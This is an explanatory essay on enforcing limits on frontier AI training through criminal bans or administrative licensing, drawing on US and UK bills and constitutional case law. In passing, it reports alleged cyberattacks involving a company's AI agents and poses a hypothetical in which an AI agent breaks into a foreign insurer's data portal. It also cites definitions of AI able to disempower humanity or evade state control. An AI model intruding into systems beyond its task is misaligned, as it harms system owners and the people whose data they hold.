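# Criminal bans and administrative licensing as ways to enforce limits on frontier AI training

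## Two ways to enforce a limit on AI training

Governments have two main legal tools for limiting who may train the most capable artificial intelligence models. A *criminal prohibition* makes the training an offense, which prosecutors enforce in the criminal courts. *Administrative licensing* forbids the training without an agency's permission, and the agency can attach conditions to the license, inspect and fine developers, and suspend or revoke the license. Legislators and campaign groups in the United States and the United Kingdom have drafted laws of both kinds, several of them in 2026. Current American law is less restrictive. States have begun to require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report incidents, but nobody needs a license to train a model.

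Most of the drafts mix the two tools, so comparing them takes some care about which part of a law does what.

### What the laws count

A *frontier training run* is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its day. Specialized chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, and at each step a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Legislators mostly define such a run by its size, using a *compute threshold*, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that triggers the law. Thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP recur in the American bills.

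Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that each complete 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they perform 10^19 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 total operations after a million seconds, or about 12 days, and 10^26 after about 116 days. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the run takes longer. Either way, it needs a building full of expensive hardware, and the developer has to plan for it months ahead.

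Compute appeals to lawmakers as a basis for limits because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Nobody knows for certain what the finished model will be able to do until it exists.

Legal definitions based on capability target the danger directly, but they are vague. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers a system that someone could easily modify to reach the human level. Because a system only has to match human performance, a prosecutor could argue that models already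 on sale in 2026 qualify, and a defense lawyer could argue for years about what makes a range broad. The bill's other main provision uses a compute threshold instead. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, and how good a proxy depends on how the law is drafted. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. It counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It also covers a developer that has begun such a run but not finished it. The threshold can change, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review it at least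 every two years in light of training costs and advances in algorithms and hardware.

But the Under Secretary may only raise the threshold. That works if training runs that were once unusually large become ordinary and harmless. If better algorithms instead let a developer reach the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the operations, the threshold would need to be lowered, which would take an act of Congress.

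Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, uses the same figure but provides a different way to change it. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills, the Secretary of Energy could replace the 10^26 definition by issuing a rule that Congress approves. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a British draft by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines the forbidden system by its ability to neutralize or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, rather than by a number. It treats compute only as a "precursor resource", whose main suppliers would have to keep a register of customers.

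### How each tool works

Under a criminal prohibition, the legislature writes a single rule that binds everyone. Officials need no contact with a developer until someone suspects a breach. Investigators then gather evidence and a prosecutor brings charges. The court can convict and punish the accused only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal *standard of proof*. For most serious offenses, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, a mental element called *mens rea*. *Recklessness* means going ahead despite a substantial and unjustified risk, though laws differ on whether the person must have been aware of it. A law that requires no mental element imposes *strict liability*.

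Under licensing, by contrast, anyone who wants to train a frontier model must first submit a plan to an agency, which can refuse permission. Whoever obtains permission, the *licensee*, must accept duties in return, typically reports, inspections and conditions on the work. If the licensee breaches a duty, the agency or a government lawyer can seek a *civil penalty*, a fine that needs no criminal conviction. They usually have to prove only that a breach is more likely than not. The agency can also withdraw the license temporarily (*suspension*) or permanently (*revocation*).

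The FRONTIER Act sets out a licensing process in detail, although it would license inspectors rather than developers. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would license "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks and methods, its procedures for prescribing fixes and keeping its methods current, its subcontractors, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

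Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a verifier can lose its license for a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, or a loss of independence. It can also lose its license if technology has overtaken its methods. Even a developer's failure can lead to revocation, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then ignored. A criminal statute cannot easily cover these cases, because conduct such as using outdated tests can justify withdrawing a license without being a crime.

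All of these tools work on people who hold or want a license. An *outsider*, meaning anyone who trains or might train above the threshold without a license, files no reports and has no permission that a regulator could revoke.

### Why most laws use both

Licensing regimes depend on a *backstop offense*, the crime of acting without a license or willfully breaking its terms. Driver licensing is an example. An agency tests drivers and can take their licenses away, and most of its work doesn't involve the criminal courts. But driving without a license is an offense, and if it weren't, people could skip the test and drive anyway without penalty.

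Legislators who start with a ban tend to add some form of licensing, because most bans have exceptions that somebody has to administer. For example, drug laws make it a crime to manufacture or sell a controlled substance, but let registered pharmacists, doctors and researchers handle it.

The Sanders-Casar bill combines a ban with licensing. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with no exceptions, and pause other advanced AI temporarily until licensing takes over. According to Stan, once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, which amounts to a license. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that firms would have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public.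 So although the bill is named for a ban, a regulator would do most of the enforcement after the first months or years.

ControlAI's draft is a purer prohibition. Nobody could get permission to develop superintelligence, and the ban would bind the Crown too. But about half of the draft's enforcement mechanisms are administrative. The Home Secretary could send inspectors, order a developer to suspend an activity, and impose civil penalties on compute suppliers that fail to keep records. The Home Secretary would also have to prescribe precautions for AI developers to keep their systems from getting materially better at certain skills, including cyberattack and manipulating people. Breaking those rules would be an offense, but the rules themselves would be ordinary regulation. A minister would write them, justify them to Parliament, and review that justification at least every six months.

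Advocates can support both tools. ControlAI, which drafted the British ban, had earlier proposed a licensing regime for AI training alongside a prohibition on superintelligence in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, built its 2024 model bill around permits and a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi says the bill's key provisions include hardware monitoring, emergency powers, and civil and criminal liability for those who do not comply.

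A legislator therefore usually combines a ban with a license and chooses which to rely on for routine enforcement. In one design, an agency deals regularly with a handful of known developers, and prosecutors step in only for the occasional outsider or deliberate cheat. In the other, the criminal courts enforce the limit, and inspectors exist mainly to bring them cases. The two designs can have identical maximum penalties and still differ in which officials respond when a developer starts a prohibited training run.

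### What the main texts would do

The table compares the bills with the two most important state laws. The British entries follow ControlAI's draft. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament in September 2026. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft's except that it uses "capability" instead of "capabilities".

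| Text | What it forbids | Who gives permission | Who enforces | Maximum sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill, 2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence; other advanced AI (10^25 and above) during the pause, and later without a charter | Nobody for superintelligence; the new Department of AI for the rest | The department, and prosecutors for the crimes | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
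| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, ControlAI draft) | Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence; automating AI research | Nobody | Prosecutors; the Home Secretary's inspectors | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill, 2026) | Developing above 10^26 without the required reports, audits and, for the largest firms, a licensed verifier | Nobody for training; the Under Secretary licenses verifiers | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general; Commerce Secretary for emergency orders | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, and a criminal offense if willful |
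| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US bill, 2025) | Deploying a system above 10^26 without taking part in federal evaluation | No license; the Department of Energy evaluates | Federal government | At least $1 million per day |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (US, 2024) | High-risk AI work without a permit | A new federal AI agency | The same agency, and the courts | Civil and criminal liability |
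| SB 53 (California, in force) | Failing to publish a safety framework or report incidents | No license | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | Failing to publish a safety framework or report incidents | No license | State authorities | $1 million for a first violation |

The two criminal bills punish people first and companies second. Sanders and Casar compare their 20-year maximum to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They don't explain "corporate death penalty" in their summary, but the phrase usually means the forced dissolution of a company. For a firm whose business is frontier AI, dissolution would have nearly the same effect as revoking its charter, except that it would also end everything else the company does.

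ControlAI's British draft would apply the same penalties, including life imprisonment, to building a superintelligence and to intentionally pursuing automated AI research, meaning AI systems that set or materially influence the direction of AI development without a person approving each main stage. The automated research clause may well apply first, since it depends on how a laboratory works today and doesn't require a judgment about what a future model could do. The 10% fine would apply to companies with turnover above £180 million, where it exceeds the fixed £18 million. For a continuing offense, the court could add up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day. After a conviction, the court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model weights, data, code and hardware involved, and normally their destruction. Obstructing an inspector or ignoring a suspension notice would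 carry up to two years in prison.

The draft also contains a wrong cross-reference. Its penalty for breaking the Home Secretary's precautions refers to an offense under section 13(7), but that subsection covers the minister's own reviews, and the offense is in section 13(9). Parliament could easily fix this, but if the error remained, a defense lawyer would notice it, and courts read penal statutes closely.

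The FRONTIER Act would not require a license to train or ban any training run in advance. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the act sorts developers above the 10^26 threshold by size. All of them must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it, and must report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual outside audit. Only "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must retain a licensed verifier. A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. Whatever it was building, a start-up that had raised $5 billion and spent most of it on training would be in the lowest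 tier if it had almost no revenue.

The penalties in that bill are mostly civil and accrue daily. Its only criminal offense is willfully breaching an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary that suspends or restricts work on a model. This offense is a narrow backstop, since it applies only after an official has issued an order to a named developer. A developer that trained a frontier model in secret would violate its reporting duties and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but without such an order it would not be committing a crime under the bill.

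Hawley's bill is the only one in the table with a minimum penalty, $1 million a day, and it sets no maximum. Unlike the others, it applies at deployment, so a company could finish a training run before the penalty mattered. The idea has since reappeared in a legislative framework from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which includes a Department of Energy program with the same name as Hawley's, the "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program," to collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

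Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law in Britain, and thinks the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to gain traction because the Trump administration supports AI development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but called for a more measured approach. Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, and added that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. The bills are still worth studying because they are the most concrete proposals available for applying each tool to AI training.

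### The law as it stands

American states have so far chosen to require disclosure. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), published by the payments-news site The Paypers, describes the two leading statutes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers. Registration resembles licensing, but developers only have to inform the state and do not need its permission.

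The FRONTIER Act includes a clause that would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan names both statutes, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets of the clause.

A state can also sue an AI developer without any AI statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after alleged cyberattacks that involved the company's AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety. A suit like this can cover testing before a model's release, which is closer to training than what most consumer law covers. But it comes after the conduct it challenges, and it gives no official a say in whether the next training run begins.

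President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order provides for developers to work with the government on whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and to give officials access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It states that nothing in its section on these arrangements authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

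Critics doubt that the administration has followed the disclaimer in practice. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a model with advanced hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps since then add up to a licensing regime, even though no single step creates one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it a de facto licensing system and points out that the administration has not released its framework, so outsiders are unsure even which models it covers.

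Even if the critics are right about the practice, it lacks most of what makes licensing useful to an enforcer. No terms have been published, so a developer cannot clearly violate them, and an official would need authority from some other law to punish a violation. Informal pressure can delay a release if the company wants to stay on good terms with the government, but it has little effect otherwise.

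### Four questions

Four things determine what happens when someone starts a frontier training run that the law forbids. The comparison of criminal bans and administrative licensing below takes them in order.

1. *How do enforcers find out?* A licensee reports on itself and admits inspectors. An outsider does neither, so evidence has to come from chip sellers, data centers, employees or a search, whichever tool the legislature has chosen.

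2. *What must they prove, and to whom?* A missing license is a simple fact. A guilty mind is not, and the British draft requires proof of intent or reckless disregard before anyone faces a life sentence for developing superintelligence. An agency that only wants to suspend a license can usually act on less.

3. *How do they stop a run?* On the arithmetic above, a large cluster passes 10^25 operations in under two weeks. Criminal trials take months or years. By then the developer may have a finished set of weights, which anyone with access can copy.

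4. *What can they impose afterwards?* The maximum in the statute matters less than the *expected penalty*, the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that anyone imposes it. A fine of $100 million with a one-in-twenty chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $5 million, a small sum beside the budget of a frontier training run.

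## How enforcers find out: reports, inspections and searches

A large training run leaves evidence in many places. The developer has invoices for chips and a contract for electricity. The software that assigns work to the chips logs how many ran, for how long and on which job, and hundreds of employees may know roughly what the company is building. This evidence exists whether the legislature licenses training runs or bans them, but that choice affects who must report it without being asked and what an official must show a judge before searching for the rest.

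### What a licensee hands over

A licensing agency starts with the developer's application. If the developer must state where it will train, on how many chips and for how long, an inspector can later compare the cluster's logs with those answers. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill that would license verifiers rather than developers, would collect much less at this stage. A large developer would need a current disclosure statement to develop a frontier model, but the statement would cover only the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, not the planned run.

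The more useful information would come later. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An outside auditor would get access to records, staff and systems once a year. A very large developer's verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The bill is unclear about which version of the annual audit report the Under Secretary would get. One clause provides for a redacted copy, but another provides for an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions.

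Even with complete logs, a regulator and a developer can disagree about whether a training run crossed a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data or to repeat work after a run crashes. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data, the run exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if the operations for synthetic data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators to respond with audits that burden everyone and add little safety. They would rather base coverage on characteristics of the company, such as its annual research spending. An agency can check spending against the company's accounts, but somebody still has to count operations to enforce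 a limit on individual training runs.

### Incident deadlines

Licensing laws and disclosure laws both make developers report when something goes wrong. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Like New York's RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. It would allow 24 hours to alert law enforcement to an imminent danger. When the deadline runs from discovery, developers that monitor their models badly can report later because they discover incidents later.

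Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into the data portal of a foreign public health insurer in June, and the company tells that country's government only in September. The delay is at least two months, about four times California's reporting limit, though how much of it would count depends on when the company found out about the break-in.

California's deadline also probably wouldn't apply to such a case. The National Law Review describes the state's loss-of-control category as covering incidents that result in death or bodily injury, and a data portal breach would not normally cause either. The FRONTIER Act's category has no injury requirement, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company could argue that an agent that broke into a website was still under control. The reports would also go to American officials, not to the foreign government whose system the agent had entered.

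A government can require companies to report without a licensing system or a ban. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes how Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on the training and security of certain large models. That act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Officials had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of defense industries, and LawAI thought an open-ended reporting duty in peacetime was unusual, though probably lawful.

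### Inspections without suspicion

Agencies also send inspectors, because the reliability of a report depends on the company that writes it. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. The rules for inspectors come from court cases about more ordinary businesses than AI.

In September 1975 an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, asked to see the work area of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The manager, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, and Barlow refused entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Barlow and required a warrant, but one that is easy to get. OSHA has to show only that it chose the workplace under reasonable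 legislative or administrative standards. It doesn't need *probable cause*, meaning good grounds to believe that this particular workplace is breaking the rules. A judge can grant the warrant without notifying the owner, so inspectors can still arrive by surprise.

Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. The exception began with liquor, in *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), and guns, in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). The government lost *Colonnade*, however, because Congress had made it punishable to refuse inspectors entry but had not authorized them to force their way in. *Biswell* involved a pawnshop owner with a federal license to sell sporting weapons. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts such a license knows that inspectors will come.

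In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception to junkyards. Five plainclothes officers entered Joseph Burger's yard in Brooklyn and asked for his license and his record of the cars in his possession. He had neither. They copied serial numbers, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested him. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for similar inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by notifying owners that they will be inspected regularly and limiting the inspectors' discretion.

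The U.S. Supreme Court, by contrast, limited inspection powers in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show police its guest register. The justices struck down the rule because a hotelier who refused could be arrested before any neutral person had considered the objection. They noted that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. They did not think hotels posed a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

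But the U.S. Supreme Court still allows an officer to issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause. The business can challenge the subpoena before paying any penalty. If the officer suspects that someone will tamper with the records before the hearing, the officer can guard them until then.

### Would AI training qualify?

AI training has no long history of regulation, which weakens the case for inspecting it without a warrant but doesn't rule such inspections out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the U.S. Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of stone quarries, which had no long tradition of regulation either. A lawyer for an AI agency would rely heavily on a passage from that decision, which the justices repeated in *Burger*. There the court reasoned that it would be absurd to exempt a dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, just because it is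 new.

The company's lawyer would cite *Patel* in response. The majority in that case reasoned that hotels are not intrinsically dangerous, even though people can misuse a room, and AI companies will say the same about data centers. The majority also gave little weight to the fact that hotels needed licenses, since every business in Los Angeles does. Lower courts have not settled how strictly to read the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless searches of a massage business in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021). A summary on animallaw.info describes a court refusing to apply the exception to dog-training kennels in Kansas, partly because the rules did not clearly warn owners to expect unannounced inspections. States can be stricter still, and according to a headnote in one online copy of *New York v. Burger*, New York rejected the exception under its own constitution in 1992.

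A frontier AI statute with licenses, detailed operating rules and a published inspection schedule would have a decent chance of surviving a legal challenge to its inspections. A criminal ban with only an inspection clause added would have a poor chance, because there would be no regulated business to inspect.

The test matters less than the volume of case law suggests. If AI training failed it, an agency could still get the kind of warrant OSHA needs, which allows inspections on a neutral schedule without suspicion of a particular company. The agency could also make access a condition of the license, or station inspectors on site permanently, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. A licensee that refused entry would then be violating its license. Courts might limit which rights a license can require a company to give up, especially if refusing entry were itself a crime, but losing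 permission to train is a milder threat than immediate arrest.

### Searches under a ban

Police enforcing a ban normally need probable cause and a particular place to search. These requirements are hard to meet for data centers, because from the outside a data center looks much the same whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Its electricity use shows only that somebody could be breaking the law. To get a warrant, investigators need evidence from the inside, such as an engineer's account, leaked messages or a suspicious order for chips.

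The wording of the ban affects how much evidence investigators need. If it forbids training above 10^26 operations, a witness who has seen the job log can supply most of the evidence. If it forbids superintelligence, investigators may have to persuade a judge about what an unfinished model will be able to do.

Subpoenas fill part of the gap. A grand jury can demand documents without probable cause, and a legislature can give an agency similar powers without requiring licenses. In *Patel*, the justices cited a 2002 Justice Department report that counted about 335 administrative subpoena powers across the federal government. But a subpoena alerts the company and relies on it to search its own files. It must also name its recipient, so enforcers can't use it against a developer they don't know about.

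Bans and licensing both also rely on tips. In *Barlow's* the justices confirmed that employees may report what they see at work and that the government may use it. According to the National Law Review, California forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks, requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their lawyers' fees. The FRONTIER Act would open a confidential federal reporting channel to the public. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

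Under a severe ban, the best-placed witnesses may be guilty themselves, which makes reporting riskier for them. The ControlAI draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offense as having committed it. It promises whistleblowers immunity if they acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches, but an engineer who worked on the project for six months before having doubts might not qualify. The immunity also covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, while the offense of developing superintelligence is in Part 2. A court might extend the immunity to that offense, since Part 4 contains the penalties, but an engineer could not be sure of this before reporting.

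The British draft gives the Home Secretary's inspectors broader powers than American police have. They could enter business premises without a warrant, either to check on people with monitoring duties or on reasonable suspicion of a main offense. They could also demand access to an AI system, test it, and forbid the company to watch or record the test. This secrecy is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass.

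### Making people report themselves

A legislature might try to avoid searches by ordering anyone who conducts a forbidden training run to report it. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination is an obstacle to such an order.

The government can demand records from people in a lawful regulated business, even if the records turn out to incriminate them. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Shapiro v. United States* (1948) and restated it in three parts in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968): the records resemble public documents, the business customarily keeps records of that kind, and the requirement is essentially regulatory and not aimed at a group suspected of crime.

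The registration law in *Marchetti* fails the test. Federal law required professional gamblers to register every year and pay a $50 tax, and tax officials had to give prosecutors the list of those who had paid. Almost every state outlawed most gambling, so registering came close to confessing. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out a Connecticut man's conviction for failing to register. It took the idea of a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities" from *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), a case about forced registration of Communist Party members. On the same day, the Court applied the same reasoning to gamblers' excise taxes in *Grosso v. United States*.

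The U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968) matters most for anyone drafting a backstop offense. Haynes was charged with possessing an unregistered firearm under a law that covered weapons such as machine guns and sawed-off shotguns. Prosecutors argued that this charge differed from failing to register, but the Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defense to both. For AI, the safer course is to make it a crime to train without *prior* permission, because a developer can ask for permission before it has done anything wrong. A crime of failing to register a run that is already illegal would be much closer to the offenses in *Haynes*.

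The privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals, and companies do nearly all frontier training. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court held that even the president of a small company had to hand over its records in response to a subpoena, although they might incriminate him. Prosecutors could use the contents but could not tell the jury that he had handed them over. So the gambling cases do little to protect an AI developer's logs, contracts and emails, whether under a ban or a license. They matter more when investigators want a founder or engineer to explain what the files mean.

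### From the regulator's file to the prosecutor's

A licensing agency will sometimes find evidence of a crime. In *Burger*, the justices saw no constitutional problem with an inspector finding evidence of offenses beyond the regulatory scheme, or with police officers conducting the inspection. An agency also doesn't have to drop its civil case when a prosecution looks likely. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Food and Drug Administration had sent written questions to a company in a civil case while considering criminal charges against the company's officers. One officer answered, and prosecutors used the answers. The Court upheld the convictions because the officer could have invoked the privilege against self-incrimination and had not. It warned that the result might differ if the government had brought the civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution, or had failed to tell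 the defendants that it was considering criminal charges.

So an agency can pass on its files, but it cannot in good faith use routine inspections as a cover for a criminal investigation. Once prosecutors are involved, employees hire their own lawyers, and engineers who used to explain the logs to inspectors stop talking. Referring too many cases will therefore make licensees less forthcoming, though the backstop offense goes unused if the agency refers none.

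The British draft explicitly allows officials to use information obtained under its monitoring and enforcement powers to investigate and prosecute offenses under the act. They may otherwise use it only for the purposes of the act, so they could not, for example, pass it to the tax authorities.

### Reports from suppliers

Self-incrimination is much less of a problem if somebody else does the reporting. A ban can include reporting duties like those used in licensing if it places them on the sellers of computing power, whose business remains legal. Under section 12 of the ControlAI draft, designated suppliers must keep a register of their customers, with the amount of compute each received and, so far as the supplier knows, its purpose. They must also file periodic returns showing their total capacity, their largest customers' shares and any material change. Every supplier, designated or not,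 must report if it knows or suspects that a customer is using its compute for an offense under the act.

The returns would need careful thresholds. The draft asks each supplier to list customers with more than a set proportion of its capacity. If a supplier has a million chips and the proportion is 5%, a customer with 40,000 chips would not appear in the return. By the previous section's arithmetic, 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in 12 days. The Home Secretary could still ask for the full register, but would need a reason to look. A customer could also split its work among several suppliers, and only somebody comparing their registers would notice.

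The duty to report suspicion is broader and depends on what suppliers can see. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, but it may not know what the customer is computing, and it has a commercial reason not to ask. The draft addresses this with published guidance on warning signs. However, inspectors may visit only people subject to the register and return duties, unless they have grounds to suspect one of the main offenses. A small supplier outside the register could therefore ignore the duty to report suspicion, and inspectors could not visit to check without such grounds.

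Supplier reports are weakest when the developer owns its data center. The draft counts anyone who controls compute as a supplier, so the Home Secretary could put such a developer on the register, but the developer would again be reporting on itself. The chip sale may then be the last transaction that an outsider sees.

### Does fear of prosecution make firms hide problems?

Critics of criminal enforcement worry that a company will hide bad news if its managers could go to prison. The usual reply is that the law can punish concealment too. ControlAI's draft British ban does so, with up to two years in prison for giving false information or destroying required records with intent to conceal. It would also let the Home Secretary order a company to preserve evidence, and it provides for a self-reporting scheme so that fear of charges does not deter people from disclosing accidents.

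A two-year sentence for concealment is a weak deterrent to somebody who already faces life in prison. Suppose managers believe that reporting an accidental breach carries a 50% chance of ten years in prison, an expected penalty of five years, and that they will get twelve years if they hide it and investigators find out. They would then expect less prison time from hiding the breach as long as they put the chance of discovery below about 42%. The concealment offense also covers only information that people must keep or provide under the supplier and precaution rules, so a developer with no duty to report an accident could stay silent without committing the offense.

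Licensees hide things as well, since losing a license can end a business. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster. Still, an agency has more ways to limit the consequences of admitting a problem. It can respond to a small confession with a corrected procedure and a follow-up visit, whereas a prosecutor can mostly just decide whether to bring charges.

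A ban can imitate this by rewarding early disclosure, as the British draft is meant to. It would create a scheme for developers that had taken prescribed precautions to report accidents, and people who informed on others before coming under investigation would face reduced liability. But the Home Secretary would have six months from Royal Assent to write the rules, while the act would take effect after three. For up to three months, a developer that reported an accident could face full criminal liability without the scheme's protection.

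## What must be proved, to what standard and before whom

Suppose investigators have job logs showing that a company's training run used 1.1 × 10^26 operations when the law allowed 10^26. The logs prove that the run exceeded the limit, but not that anyone at the company meant to exceed it or even noticed. For most serious offenses, a prosecutor must also prove that kind of intent or knowledge.

### Five levels of fault

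Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by how blameworthy they are. The table applies each level to the same overrun.

| Level of fault | What the enforcer must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Only that the run went over the limit | A faulty counter under-reported the total, and no reasonable check would have caught it |
| Negligence | A reasonable developer would have noticed the risk | Nobody compared the logs with the limit, as careful developers do |
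| Recklessness | Someone saw a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead | An engineer warned that restarts might push the total over, and the manager carried on without checking |
| Knowledge | Someone knew the total would pass the limit | The manager approved a forecast of 1.1 × 10^26, wrongly believing that the law ignored fine-tuning |
| Willfulness | Someone also knew that this was unlawful | The manager knew that fine-tuning counted, and hid the last stage under another project's name |

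The meaning of "willfully" varies across American law. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a man had sold guns without a federal license. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing rule. In communications law, a company acts willfully if it does the act on purpose, whatever it believes about the rules. A law that makes it a crime to "willfully" train without a license should define the word.

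### Why American courts look for a guilty mind

When Congress doesn't say what a defendant must have known, American courts usually presume that it wanted proof of a guilty mind for serious crimes. In the classic case, *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge ruled that this was no defense. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because stealing had always required intent and Congress had not clearly changed that.

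The Court applied similar reasoning to a restaurant owner who bought food stamps at a discount. Under *Liparota v. United States* (1985), prosecutors had to prove he knew that the law did not authorize the purchase. Under *Staples v. United States* (1994), they had to prove that the owner of an unregistered rifle knew it could fire automatically. The offense carried up to ten years in prison, and the justices doubted that Congress wanted such sentences for people who didn't know what their guns could do.

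*Ruan v. United States* (2022) is the closest of these cases to AI licensing. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized", and doctors have authority to prescribe them. The Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of that authority, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized or intended it to be. A sincere mistake is a defense even if it is unreasonable, although jurors are less likely to believe that an unreasonable mistake was sincere. If Congress copied the drug law's wording for AI, a licensee that went beyond its permission could argue that it had misread the license.

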